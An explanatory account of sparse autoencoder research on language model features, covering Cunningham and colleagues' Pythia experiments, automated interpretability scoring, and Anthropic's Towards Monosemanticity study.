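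The comments did help here. One reader asked which layer the SAE came from and how large it was. The answer was layer 2 and about 2,000 latents, but SAEs of other sizes had also been trained, so the count of 3,000 must have come from a larger SAE or from several. Another reader questioned a latent that Riggs Smith had labelled "[word] and [word]", and suggested that it only detected that the previous token was " and". Riggs Smith mostly agreed, but pointed out that deleting the word before "and" sometimes changed the activation too.

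### Scoring descriptions automatically

Reading 600 latents at two minutes each takes 20 hours, and the person reading them may judge them too generously. Agreement between SAEs is quick to compute, but it measures stability rather than meaning. Two SAEs that had both copied the model's neurons would agree perfectly, even if those neurons were polysemantic. The group needed a measure of meaning that it could also apply to neurons and to directions found by other methods.

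OpenAI researchers had published one on 9 May. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and then to test the descriptions. Cunningham adapted the procedure to latents as follows:

1. Run the model on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each and record the latent's activation on every token.
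2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show GPT-4 five of them, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what the latent responds to.
3. Give only the description to a second model, the simulator. Ask it to predict the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

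Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 as the simulator too. The group used GPT-3.5 instead, because scoring needed the probabilities the model gave its possible answers, and OpenAI's public API did not provide them for GPT-4.

If the simulator predicts $s_t$ for token $t$ and the real activation is $a_t$, the autointerpretability score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}},$$

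where $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ are averages over all the tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0. One of Cunningham's latents had activations of 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$" in a list of prices, and zero on the other 11 tokens. GPT-4 described it as responding to the dollar sign. A simulator that took this literally and predicted activity only on "$" would score 0.55 on that passage. With the description "currency symbols", and equal predictions for all three, it would score 0.98. The latent's actual score over its ten fragments was 0.38, so a low score can reflect a poor description of a perfectly clear latent.

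Most neurons had scored badly. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. There was already a hint that other directions might do better. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) recounts that the OpenAI team adjusted random directions in one layer to raise their scores and reached an average of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. SAEs are not trained on the score, so a high score for an SAE's directions would mean more than one for directions adjusted to raise it.

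### Sparse autoencoders against other decompositions

Cunningham's *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, published on 17 July, compared SAE latents with neurons, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data varies most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Cunningham scored only 40 to 150 directions per method because each description cost money.

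On the MLP neurons of layer 1 in Pythia-70M, the SAE's latents had a higher average score than any of the alternatives. The sampling favored PCA, because Cunningham took the first directions from each method and PCA's first 30 or so were much easier to interpret than the rest. ICA was at a disadvantage because it ran on only about 65,000 activation vectors. The SAE was the only MLP dictionary tested, and it had 2,048 latents for 2,048 neurons. The test could therefore show that SAE directions were easier to describe than neurons, but not that the layer held more features than neurons.

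Cunningham worried that the comparison was unfair because an SAE latent has a threshold. The latent's bias is nearly always negative, so the ReLU removes weak activations that may be interference from other features. Adding a similar threshold to the neurons and random directions helped them little, and the latents still did better when Cunningham removed their biases. However, on random fragments alone, the latents without their biases became "essentially useless". The threshold therefore seems to be part of what makes a latent interpretable.

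In the residual stream of layer 2, the SAE did no better than the stream's own coordinates, which also beat random directions. Both results were strange, because there is little reason for those coordinates to mean anything. Cunningham traced this to the mixture of high and random fragments. Some coordinates stayed high throughout a passage full of numbers, so a description such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" was enough to tell the high fragments from the random ones.

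Suppose half the tokens in the high fragments have an activation of 6 and half have 10, while every token in the random fragments has 0. A simulator that predicts 10 throughout the high fragments and 0 elsewhere scores 0.94, even though it explains none of the variation within any fragment. When Cunningham scored the high and random fragments separately, the SAE beat every alternative on both.

Cunningham changed the measure after a disappointing result, which is usually a bad sign, but showed the null result first and gave a specific reason for distrusting it. In their finished paper, the group also found an advantage on the mixed score, at least in the earlier layers. Latents that two SAEs had learned in nearly the same form scored higher than the rest, which connected the new measure to the old one. However, these may just have been the easy cases, such as a latent for the indefinite article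 "a".

### What the score misses

The procedure rewards descriptions that are too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". Wrongly including "2001" lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the test text. If 1% of fragments contain it, the chance that at least one of five random fragments does is about 5%.

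To catch such errors, Huang and colleagues wrote new sentences to fit each description. They tested 300 of the OpenAI descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the examples on which the neurons fired. Within this group, descriptions with higher scores were not more accurate.

The group's written protocol for the test skips any latent that varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so dead and very rare latents don't lower an SAE's average. GPT-4 had trouble with patterns that depended on the previous or next token, which would lower the score of a latent like the one for words after "and".

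The score also doesn't measure what a latent does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. Bills and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation instead. Huang and colleagues ran a different causal test, swapping a neuron's value between prompts such as "The year after 2000 is" and checking whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons controlled the concepts in their descriptions. This may be partly because models spread a concept over many neurons, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve. But Cunningham's July comparison included no causal test, and Riggs Smith had removed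 directions from the model only for a few hand-picked latents.

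## From preprint to ICLR, September 2023 to May 2024

On 15 September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on arXiv. They posted a second version on 19 September and, two days later, a summary on the forums with "Directions" in place of "Features" in the title. The third version, posted on 4 October, contains the experiments in their final arXiv form. The paper then went to a workshop at NeurIPS, another of the main machine learning conferences, and in May 2024 to ICLR.

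### Training on Pythia

The group trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two public models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions wide) and Pythia-410M (1,024), using text from the Pile, a large public collection. They typically trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one GPU. Conjecture had feared that training SAEs might take more compute than training the language model itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it took orders of magnitude less, but their dictionaries were only a few times wider than the stream, while Conjecture had imagined dictionaries hundreds of times wider.

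The encoder and decoder shared weights because the group expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that reconstructs it. Sharing also halved the memory needed and left only one vector per feature to interpret. It did not harm SAEs trained on the residual stream, but it made those trained on MLP activations somewhat worse.

Two of Conjecture's signs of success proved unreliable in these experiments. One was a flat region in the loss that would reveal the right penalty. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bump or knee. In an appendix, they take this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, though they say confirming it would take many more experiments. This casts doubt on the main text's aim of finding the network's "ground truth" features.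 If there are many equally good decompositions, an SAE may still be useful, but there is no special reason to regard its latents as the model's own units.

The other sign was dead latents, which Conjecture thought would appear once a dictionary had more latents than there were features. In the residual stream, with good settings, dictionaries could be at least four times as wide as the stream before latents began to die. In the MLP layers, many latents died even with the penalty set to zero, so the penalty cannot have been the cause. The group attributed this to the neurons' nonlinear function, which leaves much of the space of possible activations empty. A latent that comes to point into the empty part rarely activates again.

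Dead latents also limited what the group could claim about MLP layers. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score. That would leave fewer usable latents than neurons, which is not evidence of superposition. Early layers were an exception. Using separate encoder and decoder weights kept more latents active, and the group planned to restart dead ones in future work.

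### Scores in every layer

For the main comparison, the group trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the residual stream at each of Pythia-70M's six layers. They then applied the autointerpretability procedure from July to 150 directions per method, comparing the SAEs with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. A separate comparison on the MLP layers included the neurons as an alternative.

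They printed results for the first five latents of layer 1, in the dictionary's arbitrary order, which makes this a fairer sample than hand-picked examples:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words starting with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
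| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is 0.31, so even in an early layer the typical description predicted activations only loosely. The highest-scoring description combines the number 5 with personal names, so its latent looks polysemantic. A latent that responds to two unrelated things can still score well if GPT-4's description covers both, so the score measures how well a description fits and only indirectly whether a latent has one meaning.

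In the early layers, the SAE's latents scored far higher than any of the alternatives, but the lead shrank with depth. In layer 4, counting from 0, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues say that SAEs may work less well in later layers, but they also point to the scoring procedure. Later features build on earlier ones and may be more complex, and many are best explained by the tokens they make more likely. GPT-4 received only the text that activated a latent, without any information about the latent's effect on the output.

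The group repeated the test with random fragments only, which had made the difference in July. All the scores fell, but the SAE stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. To address Cunningham's earlier worry that thresholds gave the SAE's latents an unfair advantage, the group also allowed only the $K$ strongest PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, with $K$ equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE. The thresholds explained only a small part of the SAE's lead.

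ICA was the strongest competitor to the SAEs, but it was trained on less data. It ran on about 4 million vectors from the residual stream, up from 65,000 in July's MLP comparison. The group told a forum commenter that it had found no working GPU version of ICA, so the SAEs had trained on 10 to 50 times as much data. The researchers doubted that more data would help ICA much, because ICA cannot find more directions than the space has dimensions, which leaves none for rare features. They left open whether ICA would beat the reported result with more data.

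They theorized that ICA did well because it looks for directions whose values are far from a bell curve. Interference from many other features should add up to roughly a bell curve, so a direction that carries a real feature should stand out by its long tail of strong activations. Across the SAE latents, scores correlated positively but only weakly with skew (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy-tailed it is). The text of version 3 gives the correlations as 0.19 and 0.24, while the table beside it gives 0.20 and 0.15.

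Latents from small dictionaries scored about as well as latents from large ones, even when the dictionary had fewer latents than the residual stream had dimensions, so high scores alone are not evidence of superposition. A better argument for superposition is that larger dictionaries reconstruct more of the activation with latents that are just as easy to describe.

### Swapping a name inside the model

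The main causal experiment used the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had studied in a small GPT-2 model in 2022. The model reads a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and must predict the next word, "Bob". IOI was chosen because it was simple and other researchers already knew it well. The SAEs were not trained specifically for this task.

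If an SAE has separated the model's features properly, changing only a few latents should be enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Pythia-410M as follows:

1. They ran the model on a target sentence, the same as the base sentence except for another name in place of "Bob", such as "Vanessa". They saved its output and the latent activations $\bar f_{t,j}$ of one layer, for each token $t$ and latent $j$.
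2. They ran the model on the base sentence up to that layer and computed the latent activations $f_{t,j}$.
3. For a chosen set $F$ of latents, they moved the residual stream from the base values to the target values, and let the model finish.
4. They measured how far its predictions now were from its predictions for the target sentence.

The third step, called activation patching, replaces each stream vector $x_t$ with

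$$x'_t = x_t + \sum_{j \in F} \left(\bar f_{t,j} - f_{t,j}\right) d_j ,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. Suppose, for illustration, that one latent stands for "Bob" and has the value 3 in the base sentence and 0 in the target, and that another stands for "Vanessa" and has the values 0 and 2. Patching these two subtracts three units of the "Bob" direction and adds two of the "Vanessa" direction. Everything else in the stream stays as it was, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

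The group compared predictions using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. They chose the latents in $F$ with ACDC, an algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues had designed to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. ACDC ordered the latents so that patching the next one usually brought the output closer to the target, on average over 50 examples. The group ran it separately to order the PCA directions.

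At layer 11 of 24, the SAE needed fewer patches than PCA to get equally close to the target, and it changed the residual stream less. An SAE trained with no sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which ties the result to sparsity rather than to using a trained dictionary. The group also ran the test on five other layers, from layer 3 to layer 23.

PCA wins if one wants to change the answer completely. Its full set of directions rebuilds any activation exactly, so patching all of them turns the base activation into the target activation. For an SAE, let $\hat x_t$ be the reconstruction of the base activation and $\hat{\bar x}_t$ that of the target. Patching every latent gives

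$$x'_t = x_t + \hat{\bar x}_t - \hat x_t = \hat{\bar x}_t + (x_t - \hat x_t).$$

The last bracketed term is the SAE's error on the base sentence, which patching cannot remove. Sparser SAEs reconstruct less accurately, so patching with them ended further from the target.

The abstract says that the method pinpoints the responsible features "to a finer degree than previous decompositions". The experiment supports this only in comparison with PCA, on one task. PCA is a fairly weak baseline here, since it finds the directions of greatest variation, and these need not include a separate one for each name. ICA had come much closer to the SAE in the scoring test, but the group left it out of this experiment. They also counted the latents needed to change the answer without describing what those latents stood for. They expected the result to carry over to similar tasks, because the SAEs had not been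 trained for this one, but said this needed more work.

### Apostrophes and closing parentheses

To examine single latents, the group reused methods Riggs Smith had used in July. Latent 556 was active mostly on apostrophes. Its strongest activations were almost all on apostrophes, while its weaker ones included other punctuation. When the group switched the latent off, the token whose score fell most was "s", as expected if the model uses the latent to complete "let's" or a possessive. To switch it off, they lowered the activation along the latent's direction only until the latent became inactive, which changes the residual stream less than removing the direction entirely. Even so, the scores of about 12,000 other tokens fell at least slightly.

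The model had several apostrophe latents, including one active in contexts like "I'll" and another in contexts like "don't". The group found latent 556 by looking for the latents most active on an apostrophe after the name "Dave". Two other latents were more active there. One took its input mainly from an outlier dimension, a coordinate of the residual stream with unusually large values, and the other was for apostrophes after O, as in "O'Brien" and "O'clock". For comparison, the group showed the stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes, which also responded to many other things at middling and low values. The contrast is clear, but the group searched for both the latent and the coordinate by hand.

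The other case study traces a latent back through the model. This latent, in the last layer, predicts a closing parenthesis. To find what activates it, the group:

1. found its highest activation $M$ in their data and sampled 20 contexts where it was between $M/2$ and $M$;
2. switched off each latent of the previous layer in turn and reran the model on those contexts;
3. ranked the earlier latents by how much the parenthesis latent fell, and repeated the process on the strongest ones.

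The result is a tree of causes. According to the forum summary, the earlier layers identify all the reasons one might predict a closing parenthesis, such as being inside a date, an acronym or a phrase. Many latents in neighbouring layers had similar meanings and directions.

The parenthesis latent also helps to explain the poor scores in the last layer. The top tokens in its logit lens list are all forms of the closing parenthesis. Its meaning is obvious from this output but much less so from the varied texts that activate it, and GPT-4 was shown only the texts. This is only one example, though, and nobody had yet scored last-layer latents by their outputs to see whether the SAE regained its lead.

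A commenter on the forum liked this part best and wanted to see how latents connect through the model's weights, without running the model on examples. The group had tried this by passing the direction of a layer 4 latent through the next MLP layer and comparing the result with the latents of layer 5, but found no meaningful matches. They suspected that the MLP layer had never learned to handle a single direction without the rest of a normal activation.

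### What the reconstructions left out

One can test an SAE as a whole by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much worse the model predicts text, usually by perplexity. A perplexity of 25 means the model's loss equals that of a uniform guess among 25 tokens. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$. The later layers received only the reconstruction, so the SAE was missing a good deal of what they use, however clear its latents were.

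The forum summary is blunter than the paper about what the SAEs missed. Under the heading "Did We Find All the Features?", it gives the answer "No." It also reports an unreleased result on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream is 768 wide. The group had trained SAEs partly on the KL divergence between the model's normal output and its output with the reconstruction in place. At layer 4, with about 60 latents active per token, perplexity rose by only 2.6. The model, layer and text all differed from the Pythia test, so the new training objective may not account for all of the improvement.

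The group thought that either someone with more expertise could remove the remaining gap, or some features were not directions. They rather liked the second possibility, because the passages with the largest errors would then be counterexamples to study. They also raised a third, uncomfortable possibility, that each additional thousand latents might halve the remaining error, in which case no finite dictionary would ever be complete.

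They also warned that a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the latents were monosemantic. For example, a dictionary could have two latents for each coordinate of the residual stream, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. It would rebuild every activation exactly, but each latent would be as polysemantic as the coordinate it copies. Reconstruction therefore has to be judged together with sparsity and some measure of meaning, and the measure of meaning was the weakest of the three.

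### From version 1 to the proceedings

Between the July posts and version 3, the evidence became much broader:

| | Posts of July 2023 | Version 3, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers scored | One MLP layer and one residual stream layer | All six layers, in both places |
| Data for ICA | About 65,000 vectors | About 1 million (MLP) or 4 million (residual stream) |
| Thresholds for PCA and ICA | Not tested | Tested with the $K$ strongest directions |
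| Causal evidence | A few hand-picked latents | IOI on six layers, plus case studies |
| Effect of reconstruction on predictions | Not reported | Perplexity from 25 to 40 at one layer |

Some of the causal evidence changed between versions. Version 1 had a section on less disruptive model editing that version 3 lacks. The group had apparently dropped it by 21 September, because the forum summary covers the paper part by part and has no such section. The summary's conclusion still says that SAE features are better for "precise model steering". The corresponding sentence in version 3 says only that they help to pinpoint the features responsible for a behaviour. The arXiv listing gives dates for the revisions but no reasons.

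The IOI test also changed. In September, Cunningham and colleagues had started from an altered sentence and patched latents until the model behaved as it did on the original. They emphasised that very few latents were enough, and that sparser dictionaries needed fewer. Version 3 swapped the two sentences but kept the same formula. It also added a comparison with the SAE without a sparsity penalty, the size of the edits and the results for other layers. These additions make the test more convincing, since it is hard to judge whether a number of latents is small without knowing how many another method would need.

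Their account of the MLP layers became more favourable. In September they wrote that they had been unable to learn very interpretable dictionaries for these layers. By October they wrote that they could not reliably learn more latents than neurons, and they pointed to evidence that the method might work on MLPs. The later wording fits their results better, because the latents that survived often scored higher than neurons.

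One change to the paper can be traced to a comment on the forum summary. The commenter, whom Cunningham addressed as Scott, noticed that the paper had no related-work section and that most citations in its introduction were to other AI safety teams. Scott listed seven papers from the wider literature, most of them on making networks sparser during training. Cunningham replied that he had searched the literature on sparse coding and on decomposing activations, but had found little beyond a 2021 paper by Zeyu Yun and colleagues, who had applied dictionary learning to all the residual stream layers of a language model at once. He had paid less attention to models designed to be interpretable from the start, an approach he had never had much confidence in. He had seen almost none of the listed papers, which he said "suggests a big hole in my knowledge", and he promised to add more background.

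Version 3, posted 13 days after the summary, has a short related-work section that cites three of the seven papers. The section separates methods that impose sparsity after training, as SAEs do, from those that build it in through penalties, pruning or changes to the attention mechanism. It argues that the latter are hard to apply to the largest models and do not always make them more interpretable. The acknowledgements thank Scott Emmons for feedback. The experiments did not change. A forum reader was the first to notice the gap, which a conference referee would also be expected to catch.

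Cunningham and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at the NeurIPS 2023 workshop on Attributing Model Behavior at Scale. ICLR then accepted it for the main conference, also as a poster, the usual format there. The ICLR proceedings list Huben as first author, while the preprint and the workshop listed Cunningham. The abstract is word for word the one in version 3, so the group was making the same headline claims in May 2024 as in October 2023, including that "it is possible to resolve superposition in language models". That claim still went beyond the group's evidence for MLP layers, where the group had struggled to keep more latents alive than there were neurons.

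## Anthropic's Towards Monosemanticity, October 2023

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on the Transformer Circuits Thread on 4 October 2023, the same day that Cunningham and colleagues posted the third version of their preprint. MLP layers had given Cunningham's group a lot of trouble. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues studied a single MLP layer in a tiny model, but they used hundreds of times more data than Cunningham's group and examined the resulting latents in much more detail.

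### Why Anthropic settled on sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's researchers had tried all three of the approaches proposed in *Toy Models*. At first they hoped to train models without superposition, which would have been the cleanest to analyse. They gave this up after Brian Chen trained models whose neurons typically fired alone, found that the neurons were still polysemantic, and came up with the one-neuron example described earlier, where representing two features gives a loss of about 0.7, against 0.8 for one. An SAE avoids this problem because its own loss is a squared error.

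Classic dictionary learning methods had "significant issues with overfitting", and there was also a worry that they were too powerful. Finding the sparsest description of a vector is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it exactly, and a language model certainly isn't doing it inside one layer.

### A one-layer model and 8 billion activations

The language model had one attention layer, one MLP layer with 512 neurons, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, far more than a model of this size needs, hoping that long training would produce cleaner representations. They also expected a small model to have fewer features, so that small dictionaries, which take little compute to train, might cover them all.

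Using a single layer made the outputs easier to study. After the MLP layer, the model only converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. A latent's effect on the logits is therefore roughly proportional to its activation, and researchers can work out which tokens it promotes without running the model. But this also makes features more likely to be directions in this model, and the results less likely to hold for deeper ones. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this, and took some reassurance from Cunningham's results on models with more layers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's sequel on a commercial model, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues called the one-layer study "a particularly extreme example" of work on small models.

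The SAEs ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072, 256 per neuron. Most of the analysis concerns the SAE with 4,096. To get training data, the team ran the model on 40 million passages, took the activations for 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. This gave 10 billion activation vectors, of which they used about 8 billion, each only once.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them at four points in the first tenth of training:

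1. They listed the latents that had not fired in the last 12,500 training steps.
2. They measured the SAE's loss on each of 819,200 activation vectors.
3. For each dead latent, they drew one of these vectors at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. A vector with twice the loss of another was therefore four times as likely to be picked.
4. They pointed the latent's encoder and decoder at that vector. They kept the encoder weights small, so that the latent would fire only weakly at first and not disturb the others.

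In the main dictionary, 168 latents still never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired extremely rarely. The team excluded both groups from their analysis, which left 3,636 latents, about seven per neuron. Cunningham's group, by contrast, had been unable to reliably learn more latents than neurons.

### How the two methods differed

Huben (2023), in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, lists the differences between the two groups' methods:

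| | ICLR paper | *Towards Monosemanticity* |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the model | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Language model | Pythia, with 6 or 24 layers | Custom model with 1 layer |
| Parameters, not counting word embeddings | 19 million or 300 million | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Shared (tied) | Separate (untied) |
| Biases | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
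| Activations used to train an SAE | About 10 million | 8 billion |
| Dead latents | Left alone | Resampled |

The case for separate weights depends on feature directions overlapping. Suppose two features never occur together and have the directions $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$. An SAE with shared weights detects $a$ by taking the dot product with $a$, so when the activation is exactly $b$, it gets a reading of 0.6 for a feature that isn't there. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ detects $a$ better, because its dot product is 1 with $a$ and 0 with $b$. But it points in a different direction from $a$, so the SAE needs separate vectors for detecting the feature and for rebuilding it. A negative bias could also remove the false reading, but it would lower the true ones too.

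Bricken and colleagues saw this in their trained SAEs, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder vectors tilted away from one another. Ewart made much the same argument in reply to Huben's post. Huben saw some advantages in shared weights, which make it easier to explain what switching off a latent does, but thought no measure of interpretability was yet precise enough to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues' results for MLP layers fit the argument for separate weights, since sharing weights had made those SAEs somewhat worse.

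Anthropic's researchers thought the amount of data mattered a great deal, because more data made the latents look "sharper". This was a subjective impression, and they supported their design choices with intuition and anecdotes rather than rigorous tests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) later tested the effect of data on newer models and types of SAE. SAEs trained on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, and more data did not consistently raise autointerpretability scores, but it did make the latents more reproducible. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match in the 500-million version rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 29% at 50 million. If the same holds for Pythia, Cunningham's group had enough data to find readable latents, but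 another run might well have found different ones.

### The Arabic-script latent

Riggs Smith had checked latents by reading examples, which is slow and leaves room for wishful thinking. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents whose meaning a computer could check. They chose four, for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. For each, they scored a piece of text $s$ by how much more likely it was in the supposed context than in the data as a whole:

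$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{context})}{P(s)}.$$

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was active. The second figure, which measures the latent's specificity, rose with the strength of the activation. When the latent was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic, but above an activation of 5, 98% were. The weak activations might mean that the latent's direction was slightly off, but they matter less because they have less effect on the output.

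The Arabic latent's sensitivity, meaning how reliably it fired when Arabic was present, was lower. For example, it missed the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another Arabic latent fired instead. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent and the computed score was 0.74, compared with 0.80 for the DNA latent, 0.55 for the Hebrew one and 0.38 for the base64 one. Bricken and colleagues attributed the low base64 correlation mostly to the score, which also counted hexadecimal numbers, for which the SAE had a separate latent.

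The team also tested how the Arabic latent affected the model's output. This is a fairly independent check, because the SAE learns only from the activations, not from their effect on the output. The tokens the latent promoted most were Arabic characters and pieces of them. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script.

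No neuron matched the Arabic latent. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. The latent's direction had a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons.

This is much stronger evidence than anyone had yet given for an SAE latent, but Bricken and colleagues said they had cherry-picked all four. They could not have written a simple formula for text about fantasy games, for instance. Because such formulas don't work for abstract concepts, Templeton and colleagues later relied more on having a language model rate the examples.

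### Blind scoring and automated tests

To find out whether typical latents were as clear, one of the paper's authors, Adam Jermyn, scored a random sample of latents and neurons without being told which were which. The team wanted to avoid looking only at the strongest activations, where a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning. They therefore divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn wrote one interpretation for each unit and scored the intervals separately, as follows:

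- 0 to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation
- 0 to 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it
- 0 to 3 for how well the promoted output tokens fitted it
- 0 to 3 for how specific it was

There was also a consolation point when the output tokens that fitted were clearly separate from those that didn't. The maximum score was 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, which means Jermyn typically could not even guess what a neuron represented.

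Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but the only scorer had a stake in the result. The blinding can't have been perfect either, since anyone who knew the project would suspect that a unit responding only to Hebrew was a latent. The team said they trusted no metric more than human judgement.

They also had Anthropic's model Claude 2 describe each unit and predict its activations, much as Cunningham had done with OpenAI's models. Here too they sampled from the whole range of activations, and the latents clearly beat the neurons. But when the team weighted the passages by how often they would occur in real text, many latents scored close to zero. Latents fire so rarely that nearly all the weight falls on text where the right prediction is zero, and even a few false positives sharply lower the score. As a control, they also ran the tests on a model with shuffled weights.

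In another test, Claude received a description of a unit and a list of tokens, and had to say which tokens the unit would promote. Half of the tokens were among those the unit promoted most and half were random, so guessing would give 50%. Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons. The GPT-4 scores in the ICLR paper had not measured output effects. But the token test is easier in a one-layer model, where every latent acts almost directly on the output.

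### The same latents in a second model

Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model with the same design and data but a different random seed, then trained an SAE on it. They ran both models on the same text and measured how closely the latents' activations were correlated. They could not compare the latents' directions because the two models' neurons do not correspond.

The second SAE also had an Arabic latent, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first SAE's Arabic latent. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match was 0.72. For neurons the median was 0.46, though each neuron had only 512 candidates for a match and each latent had 4,096.

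Their effects on the output were less similar. The two Arabic latents had a correlation of only 0.23 in how much they promoted each token. In an extreme case, two latents that fired on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name *PLOS ONE*, had a correlation of 0.98 in their activations but a negative correlation in their effects. Both promoted the full stop that comes next, but their effects on all the other tokens differed. This may be harmless, since those tokens were already so unlikely there that the latents' effects on them hardly mattered. When the team counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, pairs with similar activations usually had similar effects.

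Bricken and colleagues took this as evidence that the latents were more than artefacts of the method. But they noted that this was the weakest form of universality, because both models had learned from the same text. They found some support for a stronger form in other people's work. For example, their dictionaries contained close counterparts to Riggs Smith's latents for German text and for titles in capitals.

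### Loss recovered

Even if every latent has a clear meaning, the SAE may miss much of what the layer does. Cunningham's group had measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much the layer contributes in the first place. Bricken and colleagues reported the share of that contribution that survives, now usually called the loss recovered. It compares the model's normal loss with its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and with its loss when zeros replace them:

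$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

Suppose the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.21, and the loss with zeros is 4.0. The layer reduces the loss by 1.0, and the reconstruction keeps 0.79 of that, so the loss recovered is 79%.

That was the result for the main dictionary. The largest one, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues told readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt", for several reasons:

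- They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would probably take more latents than the last.
- Some latents were not fully monosemantic or not clearly interpretable, so 79% of the loss recovered does not mean that anyone understands 79% of the layer.
- Setting a whole layer to zero may do unusual damage, which makes any reconstruction look good by comparison. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages just by training a model with a small MLP layer.

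The percentage of loss recovered depends on whether the baseline replaces the activations with zeros or with their average. In a replication on a different one-layer model, Neel Nanda found that the average alone recovered 25% of the loss, although it contains no information about the text. If that were true in the invented example, the loss with the average would be 3.75. With that as the baseline, the same SAE would recover only $(3.75 - 3.21)/0.75 = 72\%$.

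Bricken and colleagues had hoped to find a single measure of how good an SAE was. They tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data, but this did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead combined several signs, including how often latents fired and whether a person could make sense of them. In their summary for LessWrong, they nevertheless wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Engineering was a real problem, since an SAE with 100 latents per neuron on a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. But in the paper they described their search for good features as "wandering in the dark", which sounds more like a scientific problem.

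### Feature splitting

Sharkey and colleagues had assumed there was a right dictionary size and tried to find it. But Bricken and colleagues found that larger dictionaries tended to divide a latent into several narrower ones, which they called feature splitting. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more.

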